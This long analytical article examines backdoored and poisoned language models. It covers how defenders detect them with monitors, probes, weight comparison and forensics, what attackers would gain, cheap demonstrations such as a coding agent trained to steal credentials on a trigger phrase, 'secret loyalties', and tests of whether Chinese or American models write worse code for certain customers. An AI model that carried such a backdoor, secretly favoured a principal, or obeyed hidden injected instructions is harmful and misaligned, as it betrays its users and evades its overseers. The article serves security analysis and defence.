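The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks, because every malicious command in the test was the same. The researchers placed that command in thousands of different conversations, which shows that the monitor recognises it whatever surrounds it. But a monitor that catches only 5% of all payloads could still have caught this one. In the monitor's favour, its classifier had never seen the command in training, but uploading credentials to an outside address is among the more obvious things a thief could do.

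Other payloads are harder to spot. Zhang and Pei's agents leaked data through calls that looked like ordinary searches, and Pallakonda and colleagues note that existing guard programs failed to stop them. A payload that puts a flaw in a program or slants a recommendation may involve no suspicious command.

The second method works because very random settings can make the model produce the payload without the trigger. If the command appears on 2% of ordinary prompts, an examiner who tries 200 prompts has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. But the researchers already knew the command and searched the output for it. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognise an unknown command, but they have not tested this.

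Comparing the weights takes the most work because the defender has to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect, so it is a job for a hub or a safety team. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, and the defender needs the clean model to tell how much change is normal. The publisher can also lie about how they trained the suspect model, and nobody has measured how much error in the training details the method tolerates.

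An operator who has the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that almost perfectly separated triggered from normal behaviour in sleeper-agent models, some of them trained without any example of the trigger. It warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same traces. The operator has to run the probe continuously, because it detects the backdoor only when the trigger appears.

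### What an investigator can prove afterwards

Someone investigating a theft has a big advantage over everyone who examined the model before the theft. They know what the agent did, and if the operator kept complete logs, they have the input that came just before. They can then run the same model file on that input, removing one part of the input at a time until the behaviour stops.

Confirming a suspected trigger is much easier than finding an unknown one. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), researchers tested 192 possible triggers on several backdoored models, and the real one stood out clearly in every model. When they started from random text and tried to improve it step by step, they never reached the trigger, because changes made almost no difference until the text was already close. An investigator who has the trigger can also study how the model responds to it. *LLM Forensics*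 (2026) found internal features that detect triggered prompts almost perfectly, although switching off many of them did not stop the backdoor.

Without the logs, an investigator may know only the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work backwards from a known payload to the trigger that activates it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

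A confirmed trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it, which is one reason the case of the suspected comment classifier on Hugging Face remains unresolved. Models can have accidental weaknesses that act like triggers. TrojAI's researchers call these "natural trojans" and found that they often set off the detectors. An attacker can exploit them much like a planted backdoor. A publisher can also say, perhaps correctly, that the trigger came from the base model.

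The payload is often the best evidence of intent. Nobody is likely to believe that a model learned by accident to send passwords to one particular server, and the server's address may lead to its owner. Slanted answers are much easier to pass off as accidental, and an investigator would probably need private messages or a witness to prove intent.

An attacker can't recall or change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so even if the model passes every test today, a later test could still catch it. A detector invented in 2030 will work as well on a file from 2026 as on a new one. But somebody has to keep the file and have a reason to examine it. If they don't know what to look for, they may never find anything, and a negative result won't tell them whether the model is clean.

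## Which attackers would choose this method over an easier one?

Most thieves would do better with ordinary malware than with a poisoned model, because malware works on more of the people who download a file. A poisoned model makes more sense for a fraudster whose emails the model will screen, since malware on a stranger's laptop wouldn't get those emails delivered. It may also appeal to people who aren't after money, such as pranksters and researchers who want to prove a point.

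### Banerjee and Aarne's ranking

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider nation-states the most likely actors to secretly tamper with a model, because states have strategic reasons, large budgets and a history of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They rate insiders (employees with legitimate access) and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but think terrorists are less likely than states to succeed. They also list AI systems with goals of their own as a near-future danger.

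Banerjee and Aarne don't include cybercriminals among their leading candidates. They argue that tampering brings in little money compared with ransomware or stealing data, and takes more skill than the money justifies. They do consider one way to profit, in which an attacker buys certain shares, makes the models that investment firms use too optimistic about them, and sells once the price rises. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the firms would trade on the models' advice, and regulators look out for unusual trading.

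This ranking concerns frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models. To poison one before its release, an outsider has to slip text into the developer's training data and hope it survives filtering, or recruit someone inside the company. Someone who uploads a derivative model to a hub doesn't have to do either. The claim that tampering takes too much skill therefore doesn't apply to hubs, though tampering there may still bring attackers little reward.

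Attacks found on model hubs match the ranking on method but not on who attacks. In most campaigns whose purpose investigators could determine, the attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, so criminals are clearly active there. But the identified campaigns delivered ordinary malware, sometimes with the help of an altered template. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* reported no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but almost nobody checks model weights for poisoning.

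### What poisoning costs

Poisoning a small model takes less than $100 of computing. In the October 2026 post *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on a model that makes a coding agent steal credentials when it reads a trigger phrase. The company started from a public seven-billion-parameter model and a public set of training conversations, and rented a graphics processor. The trained weights that hold the backdoor make up only about 0.6% of the model.

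Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, did something similar in July 2026. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she first fine-tuned a model to switch to different JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do so reliably, and the whole process took about an hour and cost under $100.

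Other demonstrations needed similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics card to train. Chaos Labs reports taking one day in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. Four separate successes on this scale are good evidence that an individual has the resources to do the training.

But these prices exclude much of what a real attacker would pay for. The people who ran the demonstrations already knew how to train models, and a day of their time costs more than the computing. A real attacker also has to attract users, run a server that receives the stolen secrets and turn them into money. Copying a popular model's page can save some of the work of attracting users, but the attacker could use the same page to distribute malware instead.

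### Why ten, 750 and 250 are different kinds of number

Three poisoning experiments counted different things, so Paxton-Fear's ten examples do not necessarily contradict SilentCall, the study by Pallakonda and colleagues in which no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750. The third experiment, a study of pre-training by Anthropic and others, is the source of the number 250, which often appears in articles about how easy poisoning is.

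| | Ten examples | 750 examples | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Paxton-Fear | Pallakonda and colleagues | Anthropic |
| What the attacker adds | Examples for fine-tuning | Whole conversations for fine-tuning | Documents in the pre-training data |
| What the model starts as | A finished model | A finished model | An untrained network |
| What it has to learn | To write code with a security flaw | To add one exact command, but only when the date falls in a chosen year | To write gibberish when it sees the trigger |
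| What counts as success | Flawed code, "reliably" | The command on at least 90% of triggered requests | Much less predictable text after the trigger |

A finished model has already been trained on plenty of insecure code, so it probably needs little extra training to write more of it. Digital Trends doesn't mention a trigger. If there was none, the model didn't have to learn when to behave normally, which is much of the difficulty in planting a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues' models had to learn a new command, connect it to a date and withhold it on every other date, while training on at least 795 clean conversations.

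Their 750 isn't a fixed threshold even for that one task. With one mix of clean and poisoned data, four training runs that differed only in their random settings had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. A different model or command could easily need more or fewer examples.

Anthropic's researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the same number of poisoned documents, 250, worked about equally well on all of them. That number matters a great deal to an attacker who has to get text into another developer's training data, because each extra document is another that a filter might catch. The publisher of a poisoned model can generate examples with another language model, so using 750 instead of ten adds little expense.

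### A worked example

Suppose a thief wants access keys and publishes a model for coding agents. The expected return is

D × t × s × V − C,

where D is the number of people who download the model, t is the share of them who run it with tools, s is the share of those who lose a usable secret, V is the average value of a secret and C is the attacker's cost. The same formula works for malware in the same download if t is the share of people who run the publisher's code. All the inputs below are invented.

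| Invented input | Poisoned weights | Malware in the same download |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, D | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who run it with tools, or run the code, t | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who lose a usable secret, s | 4% | 40% |
| Average value of a secret, V | $25 | $25 |
| Cost, C | $150 | $50 |
| **Expected return** | **$50** | **$1,950** |

The poisoned model steals eight secrets and the malware steals 80. Malware gets the higher value of s because it can search the whole machine for secrets.

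Even if poisoning the model cost nothing, the return would rise only to $200, so headlines about $50 backdoors are little help in predicting whether thieves will switch. A higher value per secret wouldn't change which method earns more, because it would raise the return on both. If every downloader gave the model tools, the poisoned model would steal 80 secrets, as many as the easier method, but would still earn slightly less because it cost more to make.

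The ranking could reverse because the hub may remove malware long before anyone suspects the weights, which would give the poisoned model time to collect more downloads. Before costs, the poisoned model earns 10 cents per download and the malware earns $1. If the hub removes the malware after 2,000 downloads, the poisoned model becomes more profitable once more than 21,000 people have downloaded it. The ranking would also reverse if people became much more careful about running a publisher's code. With 2,000 downloads each, the share who run it would have to fall from 10% to below 0.5%.

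In a real case, the fake Qwen2 models of October 2026, the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 from repositories with more than 32,000 recorded downloads, or about 16 cents per download. That attacker mined cryptocurrency instead of stealing secrets, and not every recorded download is made by a person. Still, if the malware in the example also earned 16 cents per download, it would make $270, and the poisoned model would overtake it after 4,200 downloads. Malware's large lead in the table is partly due to the value chosen for s.

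An individual could reach either number of downloads. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with names that include "abliterated", a term for one kind of uncensored model. Individuals uploaded most of these, and some have had millions of downloads. But a newcomer has to compete with all the others and attract each user separately.

A thief also has other options besides the two methods in the table. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a worm (self-spreading program) based on a toolkit that became public in May 2026. On 1 June, attackers used it to poison 32 of Red Hat's software packages. They had hijacked the credentials for publishing these packages, so the malicious versions carried the usual integrity signatures.

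Later that month the worm reached dozens of Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, the attackers planted harmful code in the repositories, and Microsoft warned a small number of customers who might have downloaded it. NSFOCUS reports that everyday AI coding tools then ran the code. The attackers could therefore use coding agents to steal developers' credentials without tampering with a model. The repositories also already had an audience, which a new account on a model hub might never attract.

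### What surveys and critics say about real attackers

Researchers in machine-learning security have argued for years about whether the attackers in their papers resemble real ones. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It asked who could see or change the training data and who could query the finished model, then compared the answers with what six common kinds of attack require.

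All six were possible in at least some companies, but research was often "too generous" to the attacker. Papers on poisoning and backdoors tended to assume that the attacker could change an unrealistically large share of the victim's training data, while those on stealing models tended to assume far more queries than a company would allow.

The criticism about training data doesn't apply to attackers who publish a poisoned model, because they train it themselves and initially need no access to the victim's data. The generous assumptions about this attack concern what happens after the download, such as which tools an agent has or whether its user approves commands. Grosse and colleagues also note that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Many papers on backdoors report a success rate without estimating either.

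Their survey is better evidence about companies than about attackers. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through social media and professional networks, and a company can report only the attacks it has noticed. Still, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which Grosse also worked on, cites 15 interviews in which practitioners described real but rudimentary attacks.

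Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, some of them from industry, reached a similar conclusion about evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a model misjudges it. In research papers, the attacker often uses gradients to calculate which small changes will work best. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that Apruzzese's group couldn't identify any real attacker who did this. The group summed up its view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding for network intrusion detection systems, and adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes that anyone can make without knowing anything about the model.

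These findings suggest that attackers avoid complicated methods while simple ones work. A spammer who wants to beat a filter can reword the message and try again, which is much easier than getting a company to build its filter on a poisoned model.

The findings are weaker evidence about whether attackers consider poisoning too difficult. Ordinary software automatically calculates the gradients needed to train a poisoned model, and a criminal can plant a backdoor with the same tools a hobbyist uses to fine-tune a recipe assistant. The $50 demonstrations have made it harder to argue that criminals lack the skill, though it is still reasonable to argue that they don't need the method.

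### Comparing the attackers

The table compares five kinds of attacker who might publish a poisoned model anonymously or under a false name.

| Attacker | Motive | Means | Easier alternatives | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Enough for a small model; many already have malware and fake accounts | Password stealers, worms, ransomware | Often just a lost account; prison if police identify them |
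| Terrorist groups | Fear, attention, support for a cause | Small budgets and limited skill | Propaganda; using other people's uncensored models | Prosecution or military retaliation |
| Commercial rivals | A competitor's customers, data or lost time | Money and skilled staff | Advertising; hiring the competitor's employees | Lawsuits, prosecution, lost customers |
| Pranksters | Amusement, notoriety | A free account and under $100 | Defacing a page; uploading an openly silly model | Usually a banned account |
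| Researchers under false names | Proof that an attack works; publicity | Plenty of skill and often free computing | A closed test; an openly labelled model | Damage to their career; legal trouble if someone is harmed |

**Criminals** have the best reason to poison a model when they want to influence its decisions. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a backdoored model that its developer published openly. When used as a phishing detector, it classified any email from the developer's own web domain as safe, however malicious. Someone who sends false invoices could use such a backdoor if they could get the model into the company they wanted to cheat.

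A criminal might also poison a model to reach a company that scans every download for malware. Such an attacker would be patient and expect one victim to be worth thousands of dollars, perhaps because a ransomware gang will pay for access. But a public model may bring in only a few hobbyists' keys.

**Terrorist groups** would care more about the effect of poisoning than its low price. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that they might slant a model towards their cause or sabotage military systems such as drones, but that their limited skills would restrict them to crude poisoning of public data. They could now also publish a small poisoned model. However, an army is unlikely to run a drone on a model uploaded by a stranger, and a backdoor wouldn't frighten people if nobody noticed it.

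There is more evidence that extremists use open models. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. In a pilot test described in a Combating Terrorism Center article, abliterated models had almost no safeguards left. A group that can get help from such a model has little reason to spend time poisoning one for other people. Banerjee and Aarne's estimate of "moderately likely" therefore looks too high for public hubs, although it may be fair for frontier systems.

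**Commercial rivals** don't appear in Banerjee and Aarne's ranking. They have the money and staff for a better attack than a lone criminal could manage, and they could profit greatly from slanted recommendations or stolen training data. But a company has much more to lose than someone with a throwaway account. If investigators traced the model to its staff, it could face lawsuits and lose customers, even if its competitor had never used the model. It would also have to trust every employee involved to keep the secret, including any who later joined another firm.

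A rival's best chance of reaching a competitor is probably to release a poisoned model specialised for a field with only a few companies, because a fair share of the downloads might then come from competitors. Even then, it could lawfully hire someone who knows the competitor's business, or advertise its own product.

The low price matters to **pranksters** because they don't need to earn it back. Someone may well spend $50 and an evening on a joke but not $5,000. Paxton-Fear's first test could easily serve as a prank, since a model that keeps using the wrong coding style is annoying but nearly harmless. Some files in the published collections of malicious models also look like jokes.

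A prankster wants people to notice, so they would choose a common trigger and an obvious payload. Users would soon complain, and the hub could remove the model before it spread far. Most such pranks would do little damage, but one could still do harm in a product, for example if a company's customer-service model started insulting people on 1 April.

**Researchers** have released more of the publicly known poisoned models than any other group, usually with a clear label. A researcher testing whether a hub or its users would notice a poisoned model has a reason to omit the label and use a false name. Mithril Security did roughly this with PoisonGPT before revealing the experiment.

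Banerjee and Aarne's example of tampering "in the wild" also comes from a researcher, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. He placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it a way for users to get around its safety rules. Pliny poisoned training data rather than uploading a poisoned model, and he co-wrote a public account of it. The case strongly suggests that one person can influence a major model, but it gives little reason to think hostile groups are trying to.

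*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) criticizes many supposedly real-world examples of attacks on machine learning. It reviews published cases, most of them from a well-known public collection, and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, occasionally against systems in real use. Such cases show that an attack can work but leave it unclear who would want to carry it out for reasons other than research.

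If investigators find an unlabelled poisoned model with a harmless payload and a publisher who has vanished, they may never learn whether it was a researcher's experiment or an attacker's rehearsal. Researchers can avoid this by telling the hub in advance, or by leaving a dated, sealed description of the model with someone trustworthy. They should also delete the model afterwards, because anyone who discovers its trigger can use the backdoor on the people who still run it.

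## Would a state or company poison a model it releases under its own name?

A state or company could poison its own model, but nobody has publicly shown that one has. Tests of Chinese models have found censorship, weak security and code that becomes less secure when the prompt mentions certain customers. An American model looked up its owner's opinions before answering some political questions. None of these findings proves that a developer planted a backdoor, and most have a more ordinary explanation.

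This is the only case in which the developer of a popular base model poisons it on purpose, so users can't protect themselves by checking that a download comes from the developer.

### Censorship, spying and backdoors

Public debate about Chinese models mixes several separate concerns. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, for example, accuses the company of sending Americans' data to China, slanting its model's answers towards Communist Party propaganda and copying American models. All of these accusations could be true even if the model's weights contained no backdoor.

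| Concern | Example | Does it remain if users run the weights on their own computers? | Is it poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open censorship or slant | A model refuses to discuss independence for Taiwan | Yes | No, if the developer or the law is open about it |
| Weak security | An agent obeys instructions that a stranger hid in an email | Yes | Only if the developer weakened the model on purpose and hid this |
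| Data collection | A chat service stores its users' questions | No | No |
| Triggered backdoor | A model adds a flaw when it recognises one company's code | Yes | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | A model quietly gives advice that helps its maker's government | Yes | Yes |

Censorship can resemble a backdoor, because a particular topic triggers it. But users can usually see that the model is refusing, and Chinese law openly requires developers to control what their models write.

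### What is a secret loyalty?

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a state, a company or a single executive. Secret loyalties differ in how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do.

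Suppose a model helps companies choose suppliers and is secretly loyal to a steelmaker.

| | The model takes a fixed action | The model chooses its own action |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates narrowly** | If a request names a certain shipyard, the model adds the steelmaker to the shortlist | If a request names that shipyard, the model does whatever it expects to win the steelmaker the contract |
| **Activates widely** | The model adds the steelmaker to every shortlist for metal | The model looks for ways to help the steelmaker in every conversation |

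A narrow loyalty with a fixed action is an ordinary backdoor. A loyalty that applies in many situations and leaves the choice of action to the model could do far more damage, because the principal wouldn't have to foresee each opportunity. It would also be harder to control, because the model may misjudge what the steelmaker wants or favor the company so heavily that customers notice.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models were not yet intelligent enough or aware enough of their own situation to scheme for someone in this way, but might soon be. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so that judgement may already be out of date. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into Qwen models, and auditors mostly failed to find them. It is still unclear whether anyone can train a broad and reliable loyalty with current methods.

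An auditor can look for special treatment of the principal, which any loyalty involves. The auditor can send the same request about the steelmaker and about several similar companies, then compare the answers. It is hard to guess which of thousands of possible principals to test.

The paper proposes five lines of research: building test models with known loyalties, trying existing defences on them, finding out which ways of planting a loyalty work, protecting the systems that monitor models, and detecting and removing a loyalty after release. Monitoring systems need protection because someone inside a company could poison them too. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that blocks harmful requests.

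### Why a developer might do it

The strongest reason for a well-known developer to poison a model it releases under its own name is that it already has an audience, which an anonymous publisher would have to win. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Users may not know whose weights they depend on. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the company behind Cursor released Composer 2 before disclosing that it had built the model on Kimi.

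A developer may also have little choice about poisoning its model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) points out that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The rules do not mention backdoors, but they give officials regular contact with the company, which officials could use to make a private request that its managers would find hard to refuse.

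A state can also supply a trigger more easily than a lone criminal can. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a Chinese operation in 2028 that slips poisoned data into an American company's coding model. The model adds flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. In another version, the trigger is a passphrase placed in the target organisations' files by agents working there. A developer that poisoned its own model could use the same triggers without having to break in first.

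The third reason is deniability. Veracode (2026), a software security company, tested code from 18 models in October and found vulnerabilities in 38% of cases on average. A planted flaw would be one of many. If a researcher traced it to the model, the developer could blame the training data.

A patient developer could make the effect very small. Suppose a model writes insecure code 19% of the time, and 21% when it recognises a target. A tester would need about 6,300 answers with the trigger and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. But the developer would gain little, because only two more programs in a hundred would contain a flaw, and other hackers could use the same flaws.

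### Why it would usually be a bad bet

A backdoor in publicly released weights leaves permanent evidence, while a company that runs a model only on its own servers can remove a backdoor overnight and leave outsiders nothing to examine. A developer with bad intentions would therefore be safer keeping its weights private, whether it is based in California or Beijing.

Discovery of a backdoor could also destroy the developer's business. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the market value of Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, at about $65 billion in July 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so nearly all of that value depends on future customers. The state has a stake too, because one proven backdoor would make companies suspicious of every Chinese model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), China's government has directed the building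 of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds support developers with heavy losses.

Suspicion alone might not drive customers away, however. The committee recalls that small American phone companies kept buying equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE after Congress warned against doing so in 2012, because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A state that expected its backdoor to be suspected but not proven might accept the risk.

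The backdoor would also reach people the state didn't want to harm, because Chinese companies, universities and agencies use Chinese open models too. A narrow trigger could spare most of them, but a Chinese firm that writes software for an American customer might still set it off. The state also couldn't recall the backdoor if its relations with the target country improved.

Finally, a state has easier ways to spy. People who use a developer's chat service send it their questions and files, and the authorities can demand these without altering the weights. Poisoning the weights becomes more attractive when the target runs the model on its own servers, as a government agency probably would. Even then, a state with skilled hackers could often break into the agency directly and keep control of the operation.

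China's trade policy doesn't fit a plan to spread poisoned models either. In October 2026, China proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. If the government had hidden useful backdoors in those models, it would want foreigners to download them.

### What US government tests found

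To show that a developer planted a behaviour in its model, testers would have to show that the behaviour serves the developer or its government, and that it disappears when they replace one country, company or person with a comparable one. They would also have to show that similar training without that aim doesn't produce the behaviour, and that the developer hid it.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests commercial AI and looks for foreign influence in it, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. These results are far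 from showing that DeepSeek poisoned its models.

The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets around safety training), compared with 8% for the American models. These are serious weaknesses, but any attacker can exploit them against any user, including a Chinese one. A company that spent less on safety training would get similar results without meaning to.

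DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This slant serves the Chinese state, and DeepSeek may well have trained it in deliberately to comply with the law. But an ordinary questionnaire was enough to detect it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model.

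Later results make a coordinated plan look less likely. In late 2025 CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about politically sensitive subjects. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Propaganda meant for foreigners should show the opposite pattern, so censorship for the home market, or the Chinese text in the training data, explains these figures better.

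In July 2026 CAISI tried to hijack agents built on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and other models. It hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted specially designed attacks for longer than the other open models, though not for as long as the closed American ones, which ran with their developers' extra safeguards switched on. If Beijing were telling developers to leave their agents easy to hijack, it would be odd for Z.ai, which is on a US trade blacklist, to have the most resistant open model.

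CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results concern the models and not the developers' data collection. But none of its tests of GLM-5.2 searched for a hidden trigger, and its work on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 measured their capabilities, which don't indicate intent. A good result from CAISI is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

### Insecure code for the wrong customer

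Three security companies have tested whether a Chinese model writes worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes, which would be closer to a backdoor. CrowdStrike published the first study in November 2025. It gave the full DeepSeek-R1 model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and ran every combination five times. Another language model graded the code for security, and its verdicts matched a human's in 91% of a sample of 85.

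Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the answers when no customer was mentioned and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. In absolute terms it is 8.2 percentage points, or 68 flawed answers out of 250 instead of about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of single comparisons, and CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons. The wider pattern is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure.

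DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a plan for a complete answer before the refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so DeepSeek's training must have produced the refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It favours emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training for one purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. If training taught the model to treat Falun Gong as something bad, seeing the name might also make it write worse code. DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training a Llama model on R1's answers, and this model often showed an even stronger effect. The bias can therefore pass to a model built on American weights, whether or not anyone intended it.

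In May 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) adds that Kimi had the lowest overall score of the five, better than Claude's.

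There are two reasons to be cautious about the 130% figure. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight runs. The headline comparison was also with a prompt that named no customer, so it can't distinguish a model that works against Americans from one that does badly whenever a prompt mentions a government.

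Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. In Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of its researchers describes a possible cause. Some models, when told that the customer was a US agency, spent up to 150 lines of reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed and then wrote worse code. That looks more like distraction than sabotage. A critic objected that real programmers don't tell a model whom they work for, and Booz Allen replied that people at start-ups often do.

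Booz Allen also tested refusals with pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. The Chinese models' average refusal rates on sensitive tasks ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude. Booz Allen also claims in an appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8%. Still, swapping the countries is the right control, and the result is good evidence that these models protect Beijing's interests in particular. They do this mostly by refusing requests, which is visible to the user.

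The Israeli company Hirundo made a better comparison for code in October 2026, when it asked Qwen3-Coder to write applications for an American defence contractor and for a Chinese customer. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (iXBT, 2026), 70% of the American applications and 59% of the Chinese ones had vulnerabilities. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives the same gap as 19%, since 70 is about 19% more than 59. A gap of that size could easily be chance with 100 applications for each customer, but not with 1,000.

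The gap disappeared after Hirundo adjusted the model's parameters. This helps anyone who wants to run Qwen3-Coder, but it doesn't show how the gap arose, because an adjustment could remove either an accidental bias or a planted one. As with the suspected comment classifier on Hugging Face, a better test of intent would be to check whether similar models trained without political instructions show the same gap.

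The Chinese developers have said little in reply. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the news site Semafor that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". According to Jones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Their silence isn't evidence of guilt, but an account of how they trained the models would help outsiders judge whether any vulnerabilities were accidental.

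### The same test for American developers

The closest public example of a secret loyalty is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's American company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended. According to the company, the model could identify its maker and inferred that the owner's opinions mattered.

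The behaviour favoured one named person, and xAI had not disclosed it beforehand. It therefore fits the description of a secret loyalty better than anything in CrowdStrike's study does, but nobody has shown that xAI put it there. The company's explanation is plausible, because a model can learn facts about its maker from its training data, but outsiders would need the training records to confirm that explanation. In a Lawfare column, Uren (2025) grouped Grok and DeepSeek as models that "toe the party line".

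In Booz Allen's study, Claude, an American model, wrote more secure code for the US government. If a Chinese model had done the same for the Chinese government, an American auditor might well have called it favouritism. The innocent explanation is that text about US government software often mentions strict security standards, so Claude follows them when it sees such a customer. Chinese developers deserve the same benefit of the doubt until someone rules out a similar explanation for their models' behaviour.

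Overall code quality gives no sign of a national pattern either. In Veracode's ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol came first, passing 73% of the security tests. An Alibaba model passed 68%, more than any Google model on the list. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last with 44%, and nobody takes that score as evidence of deliberate sabotage.

American developers also face political pressure. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), guidance issued that December makes vendors disclose how they built, trained or modified a model. The pressure is weaker than in China, because the American order governs what agencies buy, while the Chinese rules apply to public AI services in general.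 Both governments state their demands openly, so customers can take them into account, which they couldn't do if either government instructed a developer privately.

### Bans on Chinese models

US restrictions so far rest mainly on data collection and where the developer is based. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order, which became public in October, also covers other companies' tools based on DeepSeek, but not national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The department's main reasons were that DeepSeek collects personal information and stores data in China, and that the Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that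 some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

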